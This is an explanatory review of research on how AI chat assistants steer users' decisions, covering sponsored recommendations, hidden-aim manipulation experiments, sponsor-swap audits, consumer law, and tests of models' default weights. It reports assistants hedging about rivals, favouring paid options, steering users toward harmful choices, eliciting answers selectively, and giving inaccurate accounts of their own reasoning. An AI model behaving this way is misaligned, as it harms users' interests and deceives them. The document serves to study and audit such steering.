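Salvi and colleagues used all eleven tactics in one regression to predict whether a person chose a sponsored book. Hedging about the rival books was the best predictor. People were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about every rival and no sponsored book than when it hedged about both equally. Thin descriptions of the rivals came next, at 18.9 points, followed by appeals to the reader's tastes, at 11.8.

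Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants persuaded more by playing down the alternatives than by promoting sponsored books. The data support this only weakly. Nearly every persuasive conversation contained extravagant praise, so the regression had almost no conversations without it for comparison, and praise may still have had a large effect. The assistants also adapted their tactics to each person. They may have hedged more about rival books when a reader already seemed lukewarm about them, in which case the hedging would partly reflect the reader's existing preference.

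The experiments measured which book people chose but not how much weight they gave each criterion, so they don't show how much of the effect came from a change in those weights. If the assistant warns that a rival novel starts slowly, for example, a reader might learn something about the novel, start to care more about pace, or both. A description with little detail probably works mostly by changing what the reader believes about the book, because it gives them few reasons to rate it highly.

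Averaging over participants wouldn't settle this, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and the assistant might have stressed pace to one reader and prose style to another. A follow-up experiment could record which criterion the assistant stressed to each person and then ask them to choose between two unsponsored books that differ on that criterion.

### Other experiments on steering

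An earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), came closer to isolating the assistant's influence by having it steer some participants towards one product and some towards another. Participants talked to the GPT-4 shopping assistant before making a hypothetical choice between the two products. Comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way.

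The assistant had instructions not to lie, so emphasis may account for much of the steering. About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering. The effect was stronger among them but also significant among those who did.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an assistant needs special techniques to manipulate users. Their 233 participants considered hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each participant talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

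In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim and 59.6% when it also had the added strategies. With the neutral assistant, the figure was much lower, though the paper gives it as 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, 41.5% with the added strategies and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. So an aim that conflicts with the user's interests could be enough to sway users, even if the company gives its assistant no manipulative techniques.

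Chat advice can also cost people money when no advertiser is involved. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and those whose assistant had instructions to steer them towards expensive products spent over a euro more. The products they bought had no better customer ratings. Zac and Gal think one reason is that assistants tend to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers.

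In one of these conversations, the assistant suggested spending slightly more on a T-shirt for regular wear because a better one would last longer. This suggestion might add durability to a shopper's criteria, but it also implies that more expensive T-shirts last longer, and spending data can't separate the two effects.

### Telling users about the sponsor

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this protects people from persuasion. 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI.

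The label probably failed because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

This qualifies the disappointing result for labels in the book experiment. The labels showed which books were sponsored, and the warning said that the chatbot would promote some of them, but neither explained how. A notice that explained this might have worked better. But people may also object more to a political campaign than to a bookshop promoting a title. An experiment that showed shoppers the assistant's instructions would help decide between these explanations.

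In the example of the flats, such a notice would say that the company earns a commission on flat B and has told the assistant to stress how quiet it is. Because the notice names the criterion as well as the sponsor, the user knows which part of their thinking to check. They might still discount the recommendation but continue to care more about quiet than they did before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't rule this out, because they measured people's opinions but not how much weight they gave each criterion. They also warn that people may get used to such notices, and that the notices depend on the honesty of the company that writes them.

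Users can also ask for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for one removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The study did not test people. A table could plausibly also protect the weight a user gives each criterion, because it gives them all the same space, but the assistant would still choose which criteria to include.

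### The sponsor swap

A sponsor swap is a test that changes only which option the assistant's company profits from. The tester sends the same message about the same two flats many times. In half of the runs the company earns a commission on flat A, and in the other half it earns the same commission on flat B.

The tester then measures how much of each reply is about each criterion, for example by having people who don't know who is paying assign every sentence to one. They should leave out any notice about the commission itself, since that will naturally differ. Suppose the results are as follows (these figures are invented):

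| Who pays | Share of the reply about quiet |
|---|---|
| Flat A | 30% |
| Flat B | 55% |

The user's needs can't explain the 25-point gap because the user said the same thing in both halves of the test. If there are enough replies to rule out chance, the commission must have caused the gap.

The gap doesn't show which half of the test is distorted. A reply that is 55% about quiet might suit someone who sleeps badly, and the problem would then be that the assistant plays down noise when A pays. It helps to add runs in which nobody pays. If quiet takes up 40% of the reply in those runs, A's commission lowers its share by 10 points and B's raises it by 15.

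In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to a sponsor swap on 23 models. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant told to favour certain airlines, which the researchers picked at random for each trial. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, Wu and colleagues reasoned that an unbiased source would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most 50% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of the cases where it mentioned the flight, and Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever did. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a check for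 factual errors would have missed the slant.

Newer models have replaced most of these models, but the method still works. Its 50% limit is lenient, since a flight at twice the price should seldom look better. A full swap avoids this problem by making each option the sponsored one in turn.

#### Setting the threshold

A gap counts as evidence only if it is larger than chance would produce. A single pair of replies proves very little, because assistants vary a lot from one reply to the next. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, at least one reply called a product the best while another reply to the same question did not.

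Suppose the share of text about quiet has a standard deviation of 12 points between replies to the same message, and the tester collects 20 replies with each sponsor. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12^2}{20} + \frac{12^2}{20}} \approx 3.8$$

points. If the commission had no effect, a gap of more than about 7.4 points in either direction would turn up only one time in 20, so 25 points is clear evidence of bias. The tester can check the calculation by comparing two batches of replies with the same sponsor.

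With thousands of replies, even a one-point gap would pass this test, so the tester must also decide in advance how large a gap matters. That depends on how strongly the text affects users, which the tester can learn only from a user study. If every 10 extra points of text about quiet moved 0.02 of weight from the commute to quiet, a gap of 25 points would move 0.05. In the earlier sample-size example, this would raise the share of users who choose flat B from about 25% to about 37%.

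If a regulator would accept a change of at most two percentage points in what people choose, the threshold under these assumptions would be between 4 and 5 points of text. By the formula used to size the user study, reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take about 92 replies with each sponsor. Generating that many replies costs little, so there is little excuse for running too small a test.

#### What a swap can miss

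An assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks, even if its reply is balanced. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, showed this with simulated shoppers whose criterion weights were fixed in advance. One program asked the shopper a question, and another recommended a product without being told who the sponsor was. Telling the first program only that the platform would benefit from one product had no effect. Instructing it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%.

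The trick was to ask the user to compare the sponsor's strength with a feature on which the products tied. In the flats example, an assistant working for B could ask whether quiet or rent matters more. A user who cares most about the commute might truthfully answer "quiet". An assistant that relied on this answer would recommend B, even if A is better by the user's own weights.

In Li's experiment, a model checked whether the final recommendations fitted the visible evidence, and it approved all 20 that it saw after such questions. A tester should therefore compare whole conversations, including the questions, and check which flats the assistant initially listed.

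Measuring the share of text also ignores tone. An assistant could devote 40% of every reply to quiet, whoever pays, but describe A's noise as "lively" with one sponsor and "relentless" with another. The book experiments suggest counting caveats and words for each option as well as for each criterion.

A swap can miss a sponsor's influence when both options benefit the company in the same way. If the company earns a percentage of the rent, its assistant might play down cost with every user, and swapping two flats with the same rent wouldn't reveal this. The swap also changes only a current setting, so if training on past bookings taught the assistant to dwell on noise, it may keep doing so whoever pays today. A swap can't detect emphasis that no sponsor causes, either.

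Finally, outsiders usually can't change who pays. They may be able to set up a sponsor in the developer version of an assistant, but that version may not behave like the one consumers use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both versions of ChatGPT within a second, the websites they displayed overlapped by only 12% on average.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. But the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

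The Act's exclusion for advertising is narrower than Werner and colleagues suggested in 2024, when they wrote that the Act explicitly excludes it. One of the recitals, which guide how courts read the Act, says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising aren't manipulative in themselves if they comply with other laws. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5 similarly leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

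Article 5 doesn't require a false statement, so a truthful change of emphasis could in principle violate it. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes the flats example, where the user ends up with a longer commute and a quieter bedroom. An assistant that stressed the speed of a predatory loan and said little about the interest would meet that requirement more easily. This could plausibly happen, since GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored lender of this kind in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials.

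In EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can treat an offer's overall presentation as misleading even if every fact in it is correct. Hiding a message's commercial purpose can also be a misleading omission. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, has treated a ranking as deceptive when it looked objective but secretly depended on payment.

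The hidden commission is therefore the easiest part of the sales conversation for a regulator to challenge. If the company disclosed it clearly, the regulator would have to argue that several accurate paragraphs about noise were misleading as a whole, which is much harder when nobody can say exactly how much attention noise deserves. Zac and Gal observe that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, while chat assistants influence people through what they show and how they frame it. They still think regulators could use existing law against unfair steering.

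The companies' advertising rules mostly concern where ads appear. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to users on its Free and Go plans, while Google also places them inside AI Overviews in some countries. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers. These policies can change quickly. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026 OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March and allowed some health and finance ads. A labelled ad for flat B could comply with a rule about placement even if the answer above it emphasised noise to favour B.

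Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may make such cases easier to investigate. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the resulting stricter rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Among other things, OpenAI must assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. An auditor could ask OpenAI to run a sponsor swap on the version of ChatGPT that consumers use, although the Act has no rule on how much an assistant may talk about noise.

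## Testing an assistant without measuring its users

If an assistant favours some criteria with every user, as in the habit conversation, a sponsor swap won't reveal it. A user study could measure how this affects users, but it takes hundreds of people, and companies replace their models every few months. Testers can examine the model itself, or transcripts of its conversations, at a much lower cost. These tests show what an assistant does, but not how much it changes its users' criteria.

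### The weights a model applies by default

If a user asks an assistant to pick a flat without saying what matters to them, the assistant has to apply its own default weights to the criteria. Those weights may also affect what it emphasises when a user is still deciding.

#### Value trade-offs in everyday dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, including ones about careers and friendship. Each dilemma had two options, and the model had to choose one without explaining why. GPT-4o had already labelled each option with the main value behind it, such as "fulfilment" for moving to a city and "stability" for staying in a small town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92% of them.

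The researchers then sorted the labels into four broad values: growth, achievement, security and connection. For each pair of values, they calculated how often the model chose one over the other. A value's "winning rate" is the average of its results against the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\,(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il})$$

Suppose a model chooses growth over connection in 60% of the dilemmas between the two, over security in 55% and over achievement in 50%. Growth then has a winning rate of 55%.

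Connection, which includes loyalty and care for others, had the lowest win rate in all three models. Growth did better than both connection and security. The models favoured security more often and growth less often on the women's forum than on the careers forum. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

This fits the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which talking to an assistant moved people's priorities towards personal concerns. But the two experiments used different models, and the assistants in Rahman's experiment weren't making choices, so we can't conclude that the models' preferences caused that shift.

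A value's winning rate also depends on how the options score in the weighted sum, and the study didn't hold those scores constant, so the rate doesn't isolate the value's weight. People who ask Reddit about a friendship are often having trouble with it, so the option labelled "connection" may mean forgiving a friend who keeps lying. A model could reject that option because the friend sounds awful, while still giving connection a lot of weight. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that one option can serve several values, as when someone takes a new job both to learn and to support their family.

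#### Estimating weights from repeated choices

A tester who wants to estimate weights has to control the scores. Conjoint analysis does this, and it works well with models because they can make hundreds of choices without fatigue. The tester can fit the same choice formula used for people, writing $\beta_j$ for $k w_j$, so that criterion $j$ contributes $\beta_j d_j$ to A's appeal. An added constant captures any general preference for the option in A's position. If the coefficients are 0.6 for commute, 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for rent, dividing each by their total of 2.0 gives weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25.

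Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method with hotel rooms. They told each model to decide for a user and gave it 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six other features. They then converted the coefficients into money:

$$\text{WTP}_j = -\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

This is the model's willingness to pay, the price increase that would exactly cancel out the appeal of the feature. The minus sign is there because a higher price makes a room less attractive. For comparison, the researchers used figures from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars:

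| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models valued the view less than people did, and the club and the refund much more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only to give a sense of scale, not as a standard of correctness. Still, a traveller who let one of these models choose might end up with evening cocktails they didn't want and a view of the city instead of the harbour.

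The description of the club was longer than the others because it mentioned breakfast and cocktails. When the researchers cut those details, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. They take this as a sign that a seller could make a feature count for more by describing it at length. But the shorter version also left out that the club serves breakfast, so part of the drop may be due to the missing information rather than the length. Adding words that contain no new facts would be a better test of length.

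The researchers' description of the user also had a large effect. When they described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, its willingness to pay for the club rose to 92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Gemini had probably almost stopped responding to price, and dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives an enormous number. Testers should therefore report the coefficients as well as the amounts of money.

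#### What models say about their own weights

Asking a model what it considers important would be much easier. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether the answer would be accurate. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni also asked them which attribute had mattered most to their choice.

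The researchers estimated each model's weights from 400 problems and used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named was the one with the largest estimated contribution to the choice (the largest $\beta_j d_j$ in favour of the predicted option) in only 61% of cases.

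Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the model's answer disagreed with the estimated weights 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The researchers also removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute that contributed most according to the estimated weights changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%.

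The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, so they weren't naming attributes at random. GPT-5-mini did better than average, with a match of 62% to 85% depending on the task and how much it reasoned, so more capable models may be better at this. For now, a tester should infer an assistant's weights from its choices, and a user who asks "why did you recommend flat B?" should treat the answer with some caution.

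#### Models that switch between rules

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose one product from a pair on a test shopping site, in more than 80,000 trials. The researchers could change prices and add lines such as "This product is a best seller!" For 15 of the 17 models, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 21 to 81 percentage points. In a small comparison group of 30 people who chose from the same pairs, the effect was 5 points and not statistically significant.

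Price mattered much more when the ratings were equal. For Llama 4 Maverick, being cheaper raised a product's chances by 30 points in ordinary pairs and by 93 points in pairs with the same rating. A large difference in price didn't have much more effect than a modest one. This looks like the noncompensatory strategies that some shoppers use, where they choose by rating and consider price only if the ratings tie. A single set of weights describes such a model badly, so a tester should check the estimated weights on new pairs before relying on them.

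Information about the user had a similar effect. When the researchers told the model that the user was on a tight budget, price decided most choices and the other attributes mostly stopped mattering. Someone who mentions being careful with money might therefore get a recommendation based almost entirely on rent. The assistant would have misjudged the user's weights rather than changed them, but a user who accepts its reasoning may start to see the decision as mainly about rent.

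Counting how often a product wins can also miss large differences in how strongly a phrase affects the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a sales phrase to one of two similar products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In six versions of the test, the model chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel out the phrase ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A tester could do the same with flats by raising B's rent until the assistant recommends it half the time, once with the words "wonderfully peaceful" and once without them.

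In all these tests, testers should check the results for each order of the options separately. A model that always picks the first option listed will choose each flat half the time if the tester alternates the order, so it will appear to have no preference between the flats.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the methods are now more useful than the figures. A forced choice also doesn't show how an assistant would talk with a user. An assistant that picks flat B when forced to choose might still discuss both flats fairly with a user who wants to decide for themselves.

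### Simulated users with known weights

A researcher can test the conversation with simulated users, like the shoppers in Li's experiment. Each is a model playing a user, and the researcher fixes in advance how much weight that user gives each criterion. The same method can test an assistant that has no sponsor.

The simulated users' weights should vary, so that the test doesn't depend on one kind of user. *PREF-XAI* (2026), a study of personalised explanations, draws each user's weights at random and scales them to add up to 1. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a more realistic simulated user for travel and shopping, with six hidden preferences that differ in importance. This user can also have deal-breakers, which a weighted sum leaves out. A formula decides whether the user accepts a plan, and a language model only puts the decision into words, so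 the model can't change the decision by accident.

The researcher then lets the assistant advise the simulated user, and records which criteria the assistant raises, how much of its text is about each one, and whether its summary of the user's priorities matches the weights the researcher supplied.

#### A worked example

Suppose a simulated user is choosing between flats A and B with the original weights of 0.5 for commute, 0.3 for quiet and 0.2 for rent. It tells the assistant that a short commute matters most, then quiet, then rent, and answers any further questions from its weights. At the end of each conversation, the researcher asks the assistant to divide 100 points among the criteria according to what the user has said. These are invented averages from 20 conversations:

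| | User's weight | Share of the assistant's text | Weight in the assistant's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Rent | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 |

To measure the error in the summary, the researcher can add up the differences between the two sets of weights and halve the total:

$$\frac{|0.3 - 0.5| + |0.5 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.2|}{2} = 0.2$$

The assistant has moved a fifth of the total weight from commute to quiet, which is enough to put B ahead of A, as in the original flat example. If the assistant recommends B, the user loses 1.0 by their own standard. With a real user, the assistant might have noticed something the user hadn't said, but here the researcher knows the summary is wrong.

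The share of text is harder to judge, because noise may take longer to explain than a commute. Repeating the test with a user whose weights for commute and quiet are swapped helps. If quiet's share of the text rises only from 50% to 54%, the assistant's emphasis hardly depends on what the user wants. If it rises to 70%, the assistant is responding to the user, though it may still say too much about noise to both users.

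The simulated user's wording should vary as well. Real users often say something like "somewhere nice, not too far out". An assistant that summarises a clear ranking correctly might fill in its own priorities when the user is vague.

#### Why a simulated change of mind is weak evidence

Letting the simulated user change its weights during the conversation would show only how one model responds to another model's text, not how a person would respond. The models in the shopping experiments reacted to ratings and sales phrases much more strongly than people did, so a simulated user could greatly exaggerate the effect of emphasis. It could also underestimate the effect, because a model doesn't get tired or worry about disappointing its partner.

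In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict changes in people's beliefs. 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating.

The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions were somewhat informative. But the best model's root-mean-square error was 20 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. GPT-4o tended to underestimate how much people changed, while Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it. Including each person's background and personality in the prompt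 made little difference for most models.

Newer models may do better, but these were predictions about beliefs, and predicting a change in weights could be harder. In *SimInter* (2026), researchers built detailed profiles for simulated users, and human judges checked the claims in them. Claims about how a person makes decisions did worst, with 21.4% unsupported or contradicted by the evidence. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reviews comparisons with people and reports that how simulated behaviour differs from human behaviour depends on the task, so a simulation that predicts which films people choose may not predict which flats they choose.

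The worked example is still valid because the researcher was measuring the assistant's text and summary. The simulated user only has to state its priorities clearly and stick to them.

### Scoring real conversations

Simulated users can't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. For that, researchers need real transcripts, such as the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, which dated from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three separate scales. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives these rates for severe cases:

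| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user relies only on the assistant's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | About 1 in 6,000 |

A rate of 1 in 2,100 amounts to about 700 of the conversations in the study. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate scale, it would be nearly 48,000 a day.

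#### Potential and actual distortion

These ratings measure the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what a user valued or did later, so they looked for the kind of conversation that could lead someone away from their values. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could override what a patient wants by using expert knowledge and control over access to medicines, though most doctors don't.

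The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. The last result is only weak reassurance, because a user would have had to notice that their values had been overridden and say so in the same conversation, and someone whose priorities have changed may not think anything is wrong.

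#### Delegated judgments and shifted weights

Anthropic's example of a distorted value judgment is a criterion shift. A person deciding whether to leave their job begins to weigh job titles or pay more heavily than creative fulfilment, although fulfilment is what they really care about.

But the rating scale measures whether users hand value judgments over to the assistant, not whether their criteria change. Someone might ask "was I wrong to be angry with my partner?" several times and get answers that fit the values they already had. That conversation could count as a moderate case, even though the user's weights never changed. The scale would probably miss the habit conversation, in which the user asks only about flats and ends up caring more about quiet. So 1 in 2,100 isn't an estimate of how often assistants shift people's criteria, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

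In the cases the paper did find, the assistant most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic", or told the user what to do. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

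Rating errors matter more when severe cases are so rare. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but if it wrongly marked 1 in 5,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about 40% of the total rate of 1 in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues warn that their figures give a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

#### Approval ratings and preference models

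The higher approval for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and it held on all three scales. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but this is partly by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Potential distortion also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in the assistant, its users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings.

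User approval can affect how an assistant behaves, because companies often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model favoured answers that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured taking over, it should have picked such answers more often as the samples grew.

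Their share hardly changed. The preference model was trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did little to encourage or discourage this behaviour. The prompts weren't typical of real use, so the test doesn't show how often the problem would arise. But it does suggest that a company can't count on ordinary preference training to remove the problem.

#### Tracking criteria in transcripts

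Researchers could adapt this approach to look for criterion shifts more directly. For each criterion in a conversation, they could record whether the user or the assistant raised it first, how much the assistant said about it, and whether the user later gave it as a reason for their decision. If users often cite criteria that the assistant raised first, that would be a good reason to run a user study. This pattern wouldn't prove a shift, because users may have cared about those criteria all along and only needed reminding.

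Searching transcripts for manipulative language is a poor substitute for measuring changes in users' beliefs. Shen and colleagues applied four existing detection methods to their conversations and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed. Eight of the nine scores did not correlate significantly with the size of the change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. In Google DeepMind's evaluation, counting tactics also didn't show how much influence a conversation had.

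### How these scores can go wrong

#### Penalising relevant advice

An assistant should say a lot about noise to a user who says they sleep badly. A test that requires equal space for every criterion, or one that compares the reply with the average reply, would lower the assistant's score for doing so. A better test would give the assistant credit for any difference between its replies to two simulated users, one who sleeps badly and one who sleeps soundly.

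Scoring real conversations carries a similar risk. An assistant that calls a partner's behaviour abusive has given a definite verdict on someone's character, but the verdict may be correct and the user may be in danger. Sharma and colleagues accept that in a crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before their independence. To apply this principle, an evaluator must read what the user said, not just count verdicts.

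Tests of default weights can also mislead. A model that usually picks the secure option is making a reasonable choice if the person asking has three children and no savings, so the tests need to check whether it picks something else when the facts change.

#### Rewarding bland lists

An assistant could score well on a test of balance by giving each of ten criteria one short bullet and never saying which matter in this case. That wouldn't help someone who can't decide, and it isn't neutral either, since splitting a criterion such as quiet into two bullets can give it more weight than a single bullet would.

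Polite disclaimers can also change a score. Sharma and colleagues found that the model grading answers in the preference test sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained to earn high grades from such a model might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Researchers can give a simulated user a set of weights, then measure whether the assistant helps the user reach the option that is best by those weights, as well as how balanced the assistant is. This makes it easier to catch an assistant that lists every consideration without helping the user decide, which would score well on balance but poorly on helping the user reach the best option.

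#### Missing what the assistant left out

Measuring the share of a reply's text that each criterion gets won't reveal omitted criteria, because the shares always add up to 100%. To detect an omission, the tester needs a list of relevant criteria that doesn't come from the assistant. If the decision is about choosing a flat, they could ask people who moved in the past year what they wish they had considered, and write the list before reading any transcripts.

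With a simulated user, the tester can also measure how much worse a recommendation is when the assistant misses a criterion. The user from earlier would give nearness to friends a weight of 0.2 if someone brought it up, which leaves 0.4 for commute, 0.24 for quiet and 0.16 for rent. Suppose the user mentions only those last three, and the assistant never asks about anything else. The conversation has then covered 0.8 of the user's total weight. The assistant recommends A, which scores higher on the three criteria it knows about, but B scores higher when all four are counted, by 6.28 to 5.68. Because the assistant didn't ask, its recommendation is 0.6 worse for the user than B, even though every sentence in the transcript may be accurate and well balanced.

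Real transcripts are harder to judge because a user may have settled a question before the chat began. Someone who doesn't discuss the distance to friends may already know that both flats are close to them. The tester can still look for a pattern across many conversations. If an assistant regularly leaves out the criteria on which quiet, expensive flats do badly but discusses the ones on which they do well, its users probably hadn't all settled the same questions in advance.

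## Helping users find their own criteria

An assistant that asks only about what the user mentions can miss a criterion they would have cared about, such as living near friends. But any criteria it suggests may be the assistant's rather than the user's. A designer therefore needs to know how much people leave out, and which kinds of help still let them choose for themselves.

### What people leave out

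In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well business students could list what they wanted from a major decision. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. (An objective is much like a criterion, but stated as something to achieve.) They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down.

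| | Business school, first study | Business school, second study | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already written down | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

On average, students missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked, and many of those they missed were important to them. In the second study, 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first a week later. Students in the internship study were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think about their list, yet they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, close to the 7.4 they gave those they had written down.

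Seeing an objective on a list might make it seem more important than it is. The researchers partly checked for this by also having students rate an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It averaged only 2.9, so students weren't calling everything important. But a more plausible objective could still gain weight from being listed, just as shoppers gave more weight to the tent features a store asked about. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that overlooking objectives leads to worse decisions.

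Morningstar's *How to uncover an investor's real goals* reports that 26% of participants changed their top goal after seeing a list of common goals, and about 73% changed at least one of their top three. The list may have reminded them of goals they already had or given them new ones.

### Stating objectives before looking at options

Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, developed an approach called value-focused thinking. In this approach, people start with what they want, then use that to judge their options and think of new ones. People often start by comparing the options in front of them instead. A user who starts with flats A and B will probably think of ways those two flats differ. If they start with how they want to live, they may realise they want to see friends on weeknights and look for a third flat.

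Keeney used this approach in 1995 with 12 executives at a new software company owned by the disc drive maker Seagate. In interviews of about an hour, Keeney first asked each executive to talk about their objectives and hopes for the company, and wrote these down. Keeney waited until after this to ask about areas they had barely covered, such as customers or their own careers. Each executive later received a written list to correct.

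The list also showed which objectives were a means to others. An interviewer can find this out by asking why an objective matters. By asking the same question, an assistant might learn that a user wants quiet only so they can sleep.

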